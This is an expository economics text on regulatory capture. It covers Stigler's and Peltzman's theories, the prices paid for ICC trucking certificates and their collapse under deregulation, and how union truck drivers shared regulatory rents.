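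Peltzman repeated the main regressions on the original data and found that the estimated effect was much too small because of a coding mistake and a mix-up between two kinds of logarithm. The corrected figures implied that regulation cut prices by about a fourth and raised output by more than half. The result was still too imprecise to prove that regulation worked, but it gave no good reason to think it did nothing.

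Stigler was slow to give up the idea that regulators were ineffective. Peltzman's dissertation found that federal control of deposit insurance had greatly reduced the number of new banks. Stigler told him to come back in six months "with the right answer", as Peltzman recalled in an essay quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist. By 1971 Stigler was citing Peltzman's finding, a 60 percent cut in the rate of entry, as an example of what regulators could do.

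Other studies had found large effects. In a 1972 survey, Jordan concluded that regulation made little difference to industries that would otherwise be monopolies, such as electricity, but raised prices in industries that would otherwise be competitive, such as trucking and airlines. Both results made sense if regulators protected producers. However, the finding about monopolies rested partly on the flawed electricity estimate.

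### Stigler's argument

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) proposed an explanation for why regulators behave this way. Its central claim was that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and ...".

The argument begins with the state's power to coerce. A government can tax people and tell firms what to do without their consent. No private company can lawfully do either, so an industry that can direct this power gains an advantage it could not get elsewhere.

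Stigler listed four favours an industry might want:

- a cash subsidy
- control over the entry of new competitors
- rules that hold back substitutes or encourage complementary products, as when butter producers want to suppress margarine, or airlines support subsidies for airports
- price-fixing backed by the law

An industry has to share a cash subsidy with any firm that enters to collect it, so cash is less useful than it seems. Stigler's example was the limit on oil imports, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He reckoned that oil refiners would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash if they could have kept it. But new refineries would have opened to claim part of a cash subsidy, whereas the government gave import quotas to the refiners already in business. An industry should therefore prefer cash only if new firms cannot easily enter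 it.

Stigler therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The CAB's refusal to admit a new trunk airline was one of his examples. An industry with closed entry may still want fixed prices to stop existing firms from undercutting one another.

The theory also explains why voters put up with this. In a market, people who never fly have no say in what airlines offer, and a large shipper has more influence than a small one. In an election, everyone votes, but only occasionally and on many issues at once. Learning about one policy takes time, and a single vote is unlikely to change it.

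The oil quotas cost about 200 million Americans roughly $25 each a year. Few people would study import policy to save that much. A company that received 1 percent of the industry's $2.5 billion gain would get $25 million, enough to pay for lawyers, campaign contributions and lobbying. Politicians who refused many requests for such protection would make determined enemies and win few grateful voters.

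An industry must also organise, but each firm would like the others to pay for lobbying, since it will benefit from a favourable law whether or not it contributes. This free-rider problem is usually easier to overcome when there are few firms. However, a very small industry may not have enough votes or money to interest a political party.

Stigler saw limits to what industries could get from regulation. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they tend to get more than their share of the benefits. The smallest refineries received oil quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, compared with 3.8 percent for the largest. Official procedures are slow and expensive, and outsiders get a say, as when towns oppose the closing of an unprofitable rail line. Some industries, such as used-car dealing, sell products too varied for anyone to fix their prices.

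Stigler concluded from the theory that economists who criticised the ICC for favouring railroads might as well criticise a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that lecturing the commissioners would achieve nothing, and that reformers had to change the Commission's political support and stop rewarding commissioners for their services to carriers.

### Truck weights and occupational licences

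Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in 1932–33. He expected higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, because farmers had political influence. He also expected higher limits where railroads carried freight long distances, because trucks competed mainly on shorter trips, so those railroads would have less reason to object. He expected states with better roads to allow heavier trucks too.

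He used these three measures to predict the limits in 48 states for four-wheel trucks and 46 states for six-wheel trucks. Each coefficient below is the change in the limit, in thousands of pounds, associated with a one-unit increase in the measure.

| Measure | Four-wheel trucks | Six-wheel trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks on farms per 1,000 agricultural workers | 0.0336 | 0.0437 |
| Average length of rail haul, in miles | 0.0287 | 0.0788 |
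| Percentage of state highways with a high-quality surface | 0.2641 | 0.2528 |
| Share of the variation between states explained | 50% | 24% |

States where the average rail haul was 100 miles longer tended to have weight limits about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks and 7,900 pounds higher for six-wheel trucks. Those are large differences, since many states limited four-wheel trucks to between 20,000 and 30,000 pounds. Stigler called all three measures statistically significant, but road quality was not significant for six-wheel trucks. Its t-value was 1.15, and the usual minimum is about 2.

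The pattern has other explanations. Carrigan and Coglianese, following Daniel Carpenter, point out that freight travels further by rail in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks also endanger fewer people. A legislature that cared only about safety might therefore have produced the same pattern. Stigler did not include population density, so his regression cannot separate the two explanations. The farm measure is also ambiguous, because farmers had more reason to buy trucks where the law let them carry a full load.

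The rules in Texas and Louisiana are better evidence of railroad influence. Both states limited a truck's cargo to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one and so did not compete with the railroad. Protecting roads does not explain the difference, because the damage a truck does to a road does not depend on how many stations it serves.

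Even if Stigler was right about the weight limits, truckers did not acquire them, because farmers and railroads were the ones competing over the trucking industry's rules. This supports his broader claim that organised groups shape regulation, but it is not evidence that regulated firms usually control their own regulator.

Stigler's second test used the dates when states first licensed eleven occupations, including barbers, lawyers and veterinarians. Licensing protects an occupation's members from unlicensed competitors, so he expected it to come earlier where the occupation was larger or more concentrated in big cities, and therefore easier to organise.

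Only nine of the 22 coefficients were statistically significant, though all nine had the sign he expected. When he pooled the occupations, he found no clear effect of size (coefficient −0.450, t-value 0.59). The coefficient for urban concentration was −12.133 (t-value 4.00), so an occupation with 10 percentage points more of its members in large cities got its licensing law about 1.2 years earlier.

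Stigler admitted that these results were "not robust". His data were also crude, since he used the 1930 census to describe barbers, although 14 states had licensed them by 1910. City residents may also have needed licensing more, because they were less likely to know whether a doctor was competent. As with the truck limits, the test shows that Stigler's explanation is possible but doesn't rule out the main alternative.

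### Posner's hidden taxes

Stigler's theory had trouble explaining why regulators made firms provide services that lost money. A cartel would not choose to run empty passenger trains.

Richard Posner offered an explanation in "Taxation by Regulation", published in the same journal in 1971. A government that wants to help a small town can tax the public to pay for a train, or it can let a railroad charge other customers more and require it to run the train with the extra revenue. The second method works like a tax, but legislators never have to vote for one. In return, the regulator has to keep out competitors who would take the profitable customers by charging less.

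This helps explain both closed entry and unprofitable service, but how much it explains about a particular industry depends on whether the subsidies were real. Senate investigators found little sign of them on the airlines' trunk routes. The explanation fits rail passenger service better.

Posner was also an early critic of the wider theory. In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), he considered the economists' account of capture the most promising available but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence for it.

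### Peltzman's model

In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Peltzman dropped the assumption that one group wins everything. In his model, the regulator wants as much political support as possible and can get it from both consumers and producers. Stigler agreed with the change, and Peltzman reported that they had both reached the conclusion at the same time.

Peltzman wrote the regulator's support as M(p, π), where p is the price and π is the industry's profit. Support falls when the price rises and grows when profit rises. The regulator cannot choose the two separately, because profit depends on price: π = f(p). The best price for the regulator is the one at which

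f′(p) = −M_p / M_π

f′(p) is the extra profit from a small price increase. M_p is the change in support from a higher price, which is negative, and M_π is the change in support from higher profit, which is positive. The right-hand side is therefore positive, so profit is still rising with price at the price the regulator chooses. At the monopoly price, profit has stopped rising and f′(p) is zero, so the regulator's price must be below the monopoly price.

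Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. Profit, π, is then (p − 20)(100 − p). Let the regulator's support be 2,000 + π − 40p, so each $1 increase in price offsets the support gained from $40 of profit.

| Price | Units sold | Profit | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20, the competitive price | 80 | $0 | 1,200 |
| $40, the regulator's choice | 60 | $1,200 | 1,600 |
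| $60, the monopoly price | 40 | $1,600 | 1,200 |

At $40, another dollar on the price would add about $40 of profit, just enough to offset the consumer opposition it would cause. The industry earns much more than it would under competition but less than the full monopoly profit.

The example also shows which industries should attract regulation. A politician gains 400 units of support by regulating either a competitive industry or a monopoly. If a few large firms were already charging $45, regulation would add only 25 units, because support would already be 1,575. Peltzman thought this might explain why governments regulated both electricity monopolies and competitive trucking firms, but he acknowledged that it did not explain why they had left so many competitive shops and factories unregulated.

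Peltzman assumed that each additional dollar of profit wins a regulator less support than the one before. The regulator therefore gains more from helping producers when a slump reduces their profits, and can do more for consumers in a boom. The CAB fitted this pattern when it was stricter with airlines after their profits soared in 1964 than it was in 1969, when costs were rising. The ICC did not fit it between 1910 and 1917, when it refused most railroad requests even as costs climbed. Huntington would say that the Commission still depended on shippers then. Peltzman's model can allow for that only by changing M, its function for political support, and he deliberately left open what determines M.

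### Why some customers pay for others

The model explains cross-subsidies more specifically than Posner did. Suppose an airline spends $60 to carry a passenger from a small town and $40 to carry one from a city. Under competition, those would be the fares. The regulator wants to raise $1,200 for the airline from 100 passengers in each group, and for simplicity nobody stops flying when fares rise.

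The regulator could add $6 to every ticket. But if each extra dollar provokes more opposition when the fare is already high, adding $2 in the town and $10 in the city will provoke less. The town fare is then $62 and the city fare $50, so town passengers still pay more, but their fare is much closer to cost. With other numbers, the regulator might even set the town fare below cost.

The regulator is spreading the cost of serving expensive customers across everyone, which doesn't require the townspeople to have any special influence. A newcomer could undermine this arrangement by offering city passengers a $45 ticket. The regulator therefore has its own reason to close the market, even if the established airline never asks it to, and this complicates any claim of capture based on closed entry alone.

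Peltzman tested the idea with Keeler's estimates for interstate air routes. The model predicts that airlines' markups over cost will keep growing with distance, because the regulator holds down fares on short flights, which cost more per mile. An ordinary monopolist would also charge higher markups on longer trips, where cars and trains are less of an alternative, but its markup should level off beyond about 600 miles because few people would drive that far.

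In 1968, doubling the distance of a route raised the ratio of fare to marginal cost by about 12 percent, both below and above 600 miles. Because the ratio did not level off on longer routes, the result favoured Peltzman's model over simple profit maximisation. By 1974 the pattern had almost disappeared. The Board had decided to base fares more closely on cost, and fares on the shortest routes had more than doubled while those on the longest had risen by less than 30 percent. Peltzman admitted that his model could not explain the change.

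The ICC's record also fits the model only partly. Railroads had to carry some short-haul freight for less than its marginal cost, as the model predicts. But the model also predicts that a regulator seeking broad support would spread this burden among railroads. The ICC could have done so by changing how railroads divided the revenue from joint shipments, but it did not do enough to prevent the short-haul railroads from failing.

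Peltzman also expected regulation to make profits steadier, because regulators would cushion firms against changes in cost and demand. Railroad shares moved less with the rest of the stock market after 1887, but the difference was not statistically significant. Airline shares were among the riskiest, even though the CAB regulated the industry.

### Objections and replies

Stigler wrote as though legislators and regulators were the same people. Carrigan and Coglianese object that the two groups face different pressures, and that regulators must also respond to legislators. In the CAB's case, the distinction affects who could have fixed the high fares. If the 1938 Act caused them, only Congress could fix them, but if the Board's members were responsible, the President could appoint different ones. Later economists have modelled legislators and agencies separately, so the objection limits what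 Stigler's article can explain but does not refute his general approach.

Carrigan and Coglianese also note the criticism that Stigler's theory gives officials only selfish motives, though real officials may believe in what they are doing. ICC commissioners seem to have sincerely thought that regulated carriers deserved protection, which a theory based only on votes and money would miss. But sincerity alone would not explain why a belief so useful to established truckers lasted so long.

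Carpenter mainly objects to how Stigler inferred motives. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection of essays by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, Carpenter quotes Stigler's 1975 statement that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". But a regulator can favour large, old firms without intending to. An agency that approves new drugs knows more about companies that have applied many times, so it may reasonably trust them sooner, which gives established companies an advantage even if they have no influence over the agency.

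Stigler said his theory would be contradicted if a group with more to gain and lower costs of political action lost to a group with less to gain and higher costs. This is a fair test in principle, but researchers would have to measure the gains and costs before looking at who won. Otherwise they could explain any outcome by assuming that the winner was better organised.

The historian William Novak disputed the theory's account of its own history in Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. He argued that Americans had worried about private interests controlling government long before Stigler, and that reformers created commissions partly because they thought corporations had too much influence over legislatures and courts. On this view, economists mistook an attempted remedy for the source of the problem. Novak makes a strong case that earlier reformers were not naive about business,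 but he does not show that their remedy worked, since a commission that Congress created to resist railroads could still end up serving them.

The events that are hardest for Stigler's theory to explain came soon after he published it. Congress passed environmental, workplace and product-safety laws that industry fought, and later removed controls that airlines and truckers wanted to keep, a problem Peltzman took up in 1989. Carpenter points out that drug companies had also fought the 1938 and 1962 laws on medicines, although established firms stood to benefit from the barriers to new competitors. If companies oppose even rules that might help them, it is hard to believe that industries usually acquire their regulation.

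Andrei Shleifer, another contributor to the work by Lancieri and colleagues, adds that much regulation is useful and that bad regulation often has nothing to do with capture. He blames the American pause of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine on the regulator's incentives, because officials would suffer if a few people died from the vaccine but not if thousands more caught the disease.

Fifty years later, Peltzman gave up part of Stigler's claim, accepting that industries often, perhaps mainly, resist new regulation. But once an agency exists, firms have more reason than anyone else to learn how it works and to influence it. Drug approval, for example, may protect patients and still favour large companies that can afford the trials.

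This narrower claim fits the early ICC, which shippers wanted and railroads later came to value. Stigler's original version fits the airlines better, because their trade association's lawyer drafted the 1938 Act. Even if an industry opposes a new regulator, the agency may later lose its independence from that industry.

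## What trucking certificates sold for, and what the prices prove

A trucker who wanted a new route could apply to the ICC for a certificate or buy one from a carrier already serving the route. Existing carriers would probably protest an application. A sale required ICC approval, which was usually routine. Certificates therefore had market prices, which show how much carriers would pay for permission to compete.

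In 1967 Eazor Express bought operating rights from Fleet Highway Freight Lines for $260,000. Six years later it sold them to Yellow Freight System for $860,000. No other assets changed hands, according to Reason's *Regulation of the Truckers, by the Truckers, for the Truckers*, so Yellow paid only for permission to operate.

A much larger sale followed the bankruptcy of Associated Transport in 1976. The company's balance sheet valued its operating rights at $976,000, but buyers at a public auction paid $20.6 million for them. Milton Kafoglis, an economist at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, reported these figures in *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking* (1977), which condensed the Council's *Value of motor carrier operating authorities* (1977).

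Kafoglis also had ICC figures on 43 sales of rights alone, without trucks, terminals or other assets, between 1967 and 1971. The sellers had originally paid $776,800 in total and received $3,844,100, or about $89,000 per sale. They had held the rights for ten years on average, and the total value had grown by 13 percent a year after inflation. But one seller got back the $14,000 it had paid 29 years earlier, and another received $1,000 for rights it had bought for $5,000.

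The total value of all certificates is harder to establish. The American Trucking Associations put the large general-freight carriers' investment in operating rights at about $65 million in 1963 and $300 million in 1972. But these balance-sheet figures reflect what the current owners paid, so they include almost nothing for rights that a carrier received free in 1935 and never sold. The association also reported that buyers were paying 15 to 20 percent of the rights' yearly revenue. Reason applied that range to the 1,700 largest carriers, which took in about $20 billion a year, and estimated that their rights were worth $3 billion to $4 billion.

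Owner-operators, who drove their own trucks, could in effect rent permission to haul regulated freight by working under another carrier's certificate. The carrier often kept 25 to 35 percent of the gross revenue, according to GAO, although this fee also paid for services.

### From yearly profit to a price

A certificate has value if it lets its owner earn more than the same trucks and terminals would earn elsewhere. Kafoglis gives the example of a trucker who would accept a 10 percent return on an $80,000 investment but earns 12 percent under the ICC's rates. The difference is $1,600 a year. At 10 percent interest, an investor would have to invest $16,000 to earn that much, so the certificate is worth $16,000.

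That calculation assumes that protection lasts forever. Let π be the yearly excess profit, r the interest rate and d the chance each year that protection ends. After one year, the owner has earned π and, with probability 1 − d, still holds a certificate worth V. Today's price is the expected value of both, discounted by a year's interest:

V = (π + (1 − d)V) / (1 + r)

Solving for V gives

V = π / (r + d)

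If a certificate earns $100,000 a year and the discount rate is 10 percent, it is worth $1 million if its protection can never end. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that protection will end, the certificate is worth $500,000, even though it earns the same amount until then.

Estimating profits from certificate prices therefore requires knowing how likely buyers thought they were to lose regulatory protection. Reason assumed a 10 percent return and concluded that the industry's certificates yielded $300 million to $400 million a year. If buyers had also expected a 10 percent yearly chance of losing protection, the same prices would imply $600 million to $800 million.

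Buyers' statements to the ICC give a little evidence of what they expected. Buyers had to report how much the rights would have earned them in the most recent period. Moore examined ten of these statements and found an expected return of 35 percent on the purchase price. With r at 10 percent, the formula then gives a d of 25 percent, as if buyers thought protection would last about four years. Kafoglis cautions that the statements probably reflected short-term conditions too heavily, which would make d look higher than it was.

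### The ICC's defence

The ICC said that certificate prices could not raise freight rates because it left them out of the assets on which truckers were entitled to a return. This rule prevented a spiral in which expensive certificates justified higher rates, which then made certificates more expensive. But Kafoglis was arguing that high rates caused the high certificate prices, and the rule did not show that rates were low to begin with.

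The ICC also pointed out that it approved more than 80 percent of applications. But if it had been giving away equally good rights, Yellow would have had little reason to pay Eazor $860,000. Most new grants were probably too narrow to substitute for the rights Eazor sold.

In 1972 the ICC's Bureau of Accounts observed that operating rights tended to rise in value but said it was "undecided as to the underlying cause of the increase." A later staff report suggested capping the prices or restricting sales. Kafoglis objected that this would make trucking less efficient, because carriers bought and sold rights partly to straighten out the awkward routes the ICC had given them.

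### Other explanations for the prices

Kamerschen and Paul (1978), in *The Value of Operating Rights in Regulated Trucking*, replied that Kafoglis had not proved that the prices came from monopoly profit. They argued first that truckers' profits might not have been excessive, because riskier businesses need higher returns to attract investors. Irwin Silberman had measured how much returns varied among companies in the same industry. Three groups of truckers scored between 91 and 137, while the median for 87 unregulated industries was a little over 50.

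Silberman's figures warrant some caution because rate bureaus used them to justify rate increases. Even if they are right, they explain only why truckers needed a high return on their trucks. Risk does not explain why truckers would also pay for a certificate, because investors who demand a higher return will pay less for the same expected income.

Kamerschen and Paul made a better argument, that a carrier may pay more than others would for a route that connects to its existing network. A carrier that already runs between Chicago and Cincinnati, for example, can fill its trucks more easily if it can continue to Atlanta. At the Associated auction, Wilson Freight paid $2.45 million for rights between Atlanta and Cincinnati, although more than twenty carriers already served both cities. Kamerschen and Paul thought that so many competitors would use up any excess profit by offering better service,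 as the airlines did with extra flights.

The number of competitors doesn't show that they competed on price, because they could set rates jointly through a rate bureau. Carriers might still have spent part of the profit on better service, and savings from a better network could account for much of Wilson's bid. But those savings only determine the most Wilson would pay. It had to buy the permission from another carrier because it could not count on getting it from the ICC. A certificate's price therefore reflects both the value of escaping the ICC's route restrictions and the profit from high rates, so it should not all be counted as overcharging.

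Another possibility is that buyers were paying for goodwill, the value of a firm's reputation and customer relationships. Sales by bankrupt carriers help test this because a failed trucker has little goodwill left to sell. Reason quotes the industry's own lobby saying that "even carriers in or near bankruptcy" could sell their rights for far more than book value.

In December 1937, by contrast, a bankrupt carrier's trade names and goodwill sold for only $850 at auction, as the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted. The price included the carrier's claim to a grandfathered certificate, on which the ICC had not yet ruled. One sale during a depression can't establish a general price for goodwill, but this one makes it hard to believe that goodwill explains the millions paid for Associated's rights.

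Kamerschen and Paul also noted that the price of a McDonald's franchise had risen from $950 in 1956 to about $200,000 in 1975 without help from a regulator. However, a franchise includes the use of a famous brand, which a trucking certificate did not. Anyone may also open a competing hamburger restaurant next door, whereas a certificate owner's competitors needed certificates too.

The prices seem too high to be explained by buyers avoiding the expense of applying to the ICC. Bankruptcy sales can't show this, because buying a failed carrier's certificate also saves an application. But Bee Line's application cost about $1,500, while the average price in the 43 sales was about $89,000. A contested application for a major route could cost far more, but largely because established carriers could fight it, so the saving would be another result of entry control.

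Kamerschen and Paul were right to doubt the industry-wide totals. Many of Associated's rights attracted no bids, and other carriers advertised rights that nobody wanted. Kafoglis's 43 sales included only rights that found a buyer, so they probably overstate both the value of an average certificate and how fast it grew. Kamerschen and Paul also asked whether the auction had come at a peak in demand. Moore (1983), in *Rail and Truck Reform*, later found that the average sale price peaked in 1976, at $579,000 in 1982 dollars, among the years from 1975 to 1982, though the 1976 average was based on only 17 sales.

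### Tullock's transitional gains trap

Suppose a trucker who received a certificate for free in 1935 now sells it for $1 million and retires. The buyer earns $100,000 a year in excess profit, a 10 percent return that is no more than the money would have earned elsewhere. Shippers still pay the high rates, but the carrier that collects them is no better off than an ordinary business. If Congress then opens the route to everyone, the buyer loses $1 million and the retired trucker keeps the gain.

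The economist Gordon Tullock called this the transitional gains trap in 1975. The benefit of a protected market goes mostly to the firms that hold the rights when protection begins or increases. Later owners pay for that benefit when they buy the rights, so they gain little from the policy but would lose heavily from its repeal. Truckers could therefore earn ordinary returns on their investments, including certificates, and still have a strong reason to oppose deregulation.

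The transport lobby also argued that carriers had paid large sums for their rights, so it would be unfair for them to lose the expected profits without compensation. FEE, a free-market foundation that favoured deregulation, listed this among the lobby's main objections.

This argument is strongest for buyers who had good reason to think the controls were permanent. A buyer who expected a 10 percent yearly chance of repeal would have paid only $500,000 for the same certificate and earned 20 percent a year while protection lasted. The discount would already have compensated that buyer for the risk. Carriers that still held grandfathered rights had paid nothing for them, although some of their shareholders had paid for them through the price of their shares.

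### The collapse in value

The ICC began to let in more competitors in the late 1970s, before Congress changed the law. Moore found that certificates sold for an average of well over $400,000 in 1975–78, measured in 1982 dollars. In 1979 the average was about $55,000. Moore's sample for 1980 contained only four sales, and in 1981 and 1982 carriers sold only a few certificates, for negligible amounts.

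The economy was also weak in these years, but Breen argues that a recession could not have made certificates worthless, because their value depended on profits far into the future. The formula supports this. If a certificate worth $1 million earns no excess profit for two years and its normal profit after that, its value falls only to about $826,000. If yearly profit had not changed, d would have had to rise from zero to about 75 percent to produce the 1979 fall in price. Buyers must have expected protection to end very soon, or have seen new competitors already taking the profits.

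The collapse in certificate prices is also the best evidence against the other explanations. Easier entry gave carriers no reason to value a good network or loyal customers less, yet certificates lost nearly all their value. Applications did become cheaper and more likely to succeed, which would reduce what a buyer saved by not having to apply, but this happened because the ICC had stopped protecting established carriers.

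In October 1980 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, concluded that interstate operating rights had permanently lost substantial value. In December it told carriers to write them off. Carriers' balance sheets had listed the rights at $785 million in July. The 100 largest carriers wrote off $431.5 million in the second half of the year, including $33.9 million at Consolidated Freightways and $30.9 million at Yellow. The larger general-freight carriers reported a combined net loss of $77 million for 1980.

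These write-offs understate the fall in market value because they exclude the rise in value of rights that carriers had received free or bought cheaply long before. They better reflect the losses of recent buyers caught in Tullock's trap.

Congress did not buy the certificates back, but carriers could deduct their loss from taxable income. At the 46 percent corporate tax rate then in force, a profitable carrier that had paid $1 million for its rights could save at most $460,000 in tax. A carrier with grandfathered rights had no purchase price to deduct.

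Unlike certificate sales, share prices reflect the value of all the rights a company held, including those it never sold. Rose (1985), in *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry*, studied how trucking companies' share prices responded to announcements about deregulation. The declines implied a loss of expected profits worth 8 to 19 percent of the companies' total value. This is good evidence that regulation had created monopoly profits and that owners had received at least some of them.

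Rose's figures may understate those profits, because a share price responds only to the part of an announcement that investors had not expected. If they already thought deregulation was likely, shares would have lost some of their value before the announcement. Share prices also leave out any rent that had gone to drivers as higher pay. Rose found that the effect on a company's shares varied with its unionisation, efficiency and type of service.

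## How truck drivers and airline workers shared the gains

A union has trouble raising pay when customers can switch to a cheaper supplier. Suppose a carrier spends $500 to haul a load, including $300 in wages, and the drivers' union wins a 20 percent raise, which brings the cost to $560. If a new nonunion firm can haul the load for $500, the union carrier loses the freight and its drivers lose their jobs. But if the ICC keeps that firm out, and the existing carriers all pay the new wage and file the higher rate together through their rate bureau, the shipper has to pay more, ship less or buy its own trucks.

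### The National Master Freight Agreement

In 1964 James R. Hoffa, president of the drivers' union, the International Brotherhood of Teamsters, brought most general-freight carriers under one national contract, the National Master Freight Agreement. *Paying the Toll* (Belzer 1994) describes how Hoffa held wages down in some regions and raised them in others until union drivers earned similar pay across the country. By the mid-1970s the employers' federation that negotiated the agreement represented 800 to 1,000 carriers, and many other carriers copied the agreement's terms.

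Carriers under the agreement could not undercut each other by paying workers less. Each new contract raised all their costs at once, so they all had reason to ask for higher rates, and the rate bureaus let them ask jointly. Some large carriers may have gained from an expensive contract. The 1970 agreement added most to the cost of local pickup and delivery, which made up 65 to 75 percent of costs for small carriers but only 25 to 35 percent for large ones.

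Truckers' wages had caught up with those of car and steel workers by the mid-1960s and rose again after 1970. But shippers could use their own trucks or unregulated ones instead. According to GAO's *Effects Of Regulatory Reform On Unemployment In The Trucking Industry* (1982), the tonnage of large general-freight carriers fell by 4 percent a year between 1972 and 1980, while tonnage in the rest of the industry grew by 1 percent. High rates were probably already reducing the Teamsters' work before Congress changed the law.

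### Airline strikes and the Mutual Aid Pact

Airline unions had no national contract. Each craft, such as pilots or mechanics, bargained separately with each airline. The unions' strength came from the threat of a strike, which could shut down an airline and send its passengers to competitors.

In 1958 six airlines responded with the Mutual Aid Pact. If a strike grounded one of them, the others would give it the extra revenue they earned from its passengers, minus the cost of carrying them. The CAB approved the pact, which protected it from antitrust law. Later versions also guaranteed a struck airline part of its normal operating expenses.

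The pact shows that regulated airlines still cared how much they paid their workers. The Board based fares on costs across the industry, so an airline that agreed to a much higher wage than its competitors could not expect a fare increase to cover the difference. Airlines could more easily pass a wage increase on to passengers once all of them had accepted a similar one.

### Measuring the drivers' share

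Thomas Gale Moore argued in 1978 that organised labour was one of the main beneficiaries of trucking regulation. He later wrote in Econlib that union workers at ICC-regulated carriers earned about 50 percent more than comparable workers in other industries. But that gap alone doesn't show how much these workers gained from regulation. Union carriers might have hired better drivers, or the Teamsters might have been strong enough to win high pay in an open market.

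Deregulation helps show whether union drivers earned more because they shared the rent from regulation or because they were more skilled. Letting in new carriers removes the rent but does not suddenly make union drivers less skilled. If their premium over nonunion drivers then falls, the fall is an estimate of what they had gained from the controls. Comparing them with other drivers matters because real wages were falling in much of the economy. Drivers of manufacturers' own trucks are a particularly useful comparison because the ICC had not regulated their employers' rates.

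Rose (1987), in *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, found that the union premium fell from 50 percent to less than 30 percent. If a nonunion driver earned $20,000 throughout, a union driver's pay would have dropped from $30,000 to less than $26,000. In total, union workers lost between $950 million and $1.6 billion a year. Rose concluded that they had been receiving more than two-thirds of the industry's rent and that owners got much of the rest. Nonunion drivers and drivers outside the regulated industry had gained little or nothing.

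Hirsch (1988) reached a similar result using household data from the Current Population Survey for 1973 to 1985. Union drivers' hourly earnings fell after deregulation, while nonunion drivers' pay moved much like that of similar nonunion workers in the rest of the economy. As the rent-sharing explanation predicts, the union premium shrank mainly among the carriers the ICC had regulated, which hauled other firms' freight, and in regions with the most nonunion trucking.

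Union drivers still earned much more than nonunion drivers. In *Trucking Deregulation and Labor Earnings*, Hirsch (1993) estimated the premium at about 49 percent in the 1970s and 35 percent or less in the 1980s (converted from his log estimates). The premium was far smaller when he followed the same people over time, which suggests that part of the gap existed because union carriers hired better drivers. But this smaller estimate relies on people who changed union status, and it is too low because surveys record some people's membership wrongly. Driver quality would also explain the fall in the premium only if union carriers had lost much of their hiring advantage after 1980.

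Company records seem to contradict the household surveys. *Compensation, unionization, and deregulation in the motor carrier industry* found that deregulation hardly changed average pay at the union firms that survived, but affected it much more at nonunion firms. Belzer's figures for large general-freight carriers also show the union premium rising from 14.1 percent in 1977 to 24.3 percent in 1990. Average earnings fell by 19.6 percent at union carriers and 28.6 percent at nonunion ones.

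The difference comes partly from which firms remained. Many union carriers closed, so the surviving carriers' records leave out workers who lost their jobs. The nonunion group also changed as truckload carriers entered. These carriers haul full loads for one customer at a time and needed little more than trucks and drivers to start. Less-than-truckload carriers combine small shipments from many customers and need a network of terminals, which makes entry harder. The Teamsters kept their position best where new carriers still had difficulty competing. By 1991 the union was present at 69 percent of the large less-than-truckload carriers but only 24 percent of the large truckload carriers.

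Regulation did not always produce large rents for workers. *Motor Bus Driver Earnings in Regulated and Deregulated Environments* (1994) found no fall in the union premium among bus drivers after deregulation, because union and nonunion wages both declined. This suggests that regulated firms must earn rents before a union can win a share of them.

### Recession and union decline

The first years of trucking reform coincided with a severe slump. By early 1982, intercity truck tonnage was about 34 percent below its 1979 peak, according to Mabley and Strack's *A Green Light for Trucking Efficiency*. The Teamsters told Congress in June 1981 that almost 100,000 members had lost their jobs, and blamed deregulation as well as the recession.

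Trucking unemployment averaged 6.9 percent in the six quarters before the Motor Carrier Act of July 1980 and 9.3 percent in the six quarters after it. The General Accounting Office thought the recession was the likely cause of the increase. A statistical model using inflation, manufacturing output and unemployment in factories and construction explained 81 percent of the variation in trucking unemployment, and adding a variable for the Act raised that to only 83 percent.

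The test did not isolate the effect of deregulation very well, because the ICC had been admitting more competitors since 1977 and GAO's "before" period already included some of the change. The Teamsters' estimate was worse. The union had surveyed 37 of its 350 local branches, choosing ones it expected to cooperate, and counted layoffs without finding out whether the workers had found other jobs. It also gave Congress a list of 416 carriers that had supposedly failed since August 1980, but ICC records confirmed at most 59 of them as regulated carriers that had closed in that period.

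A recession explains the lost jobs better than it explains the smaller union premium. It does not explain why the premium shrank mainly in the formerly regulated part of trucking, or why it stayed lower through the recovery of the 1980s.

Falling union membership is not a separate explanation either. The number of workers under the master agreement had been declining since 1970, but the drop grew from 2 percent between the 1976 and 1979 contracts to 12 percent between the 1979 and 1982 contracts. In 1981 those workers earned an average of $12.74 an hour, compared with $8.60 for nonunion employees driving for private companies. The Teamsters lost members because of that difference once cheaper carriers could compete for the same freight. Hirsch concluded in 1988 that the union would have had to accept much larger pay cuts to prevent the decline. The fall in the premium understates what workers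 lost because it excludes those who no longer had union jobs.

### Belzer's case against deregulation

Belzer disputes that high union wages were mostly rent. Car and steel workers earned similar pay without an agency to keep out their employers' competitors. Trucking also meant long hours and weeks away from home, so carriers may have needed to pay well to attract careful drivers. On this view, deregulation let carriers compete by hiring less qualified people and making them work harder.

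Average yearly earnings for nonsupervisory workers in trucking and warehousing fell by 26.8 percent after inflation between 1978 and 1990, a loss of almost $6,700 in 1982–84 dollars. Other manufacturing and service workers lost about $1,900. Many truckload drivers received no pay for loading, unloading or waiting. In 1991 long-distance truckload drivers earned an average of 22.6 cents a mile, while drivers for national less-than-truckload carriers earned 38.9 cents.

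Belzer concluded that 83 percent of the gain from trucking deregulation was a transfer from workers to shippers. The figure came from a Brookings Institution study, which had estimated that 83 percent of shippers' gains came from lower rates and the rest from faster service. But carriers can also cut rates by running fewer empty trucks or accepting lower profits, so the reduction did not necessarily come entirely from wages.

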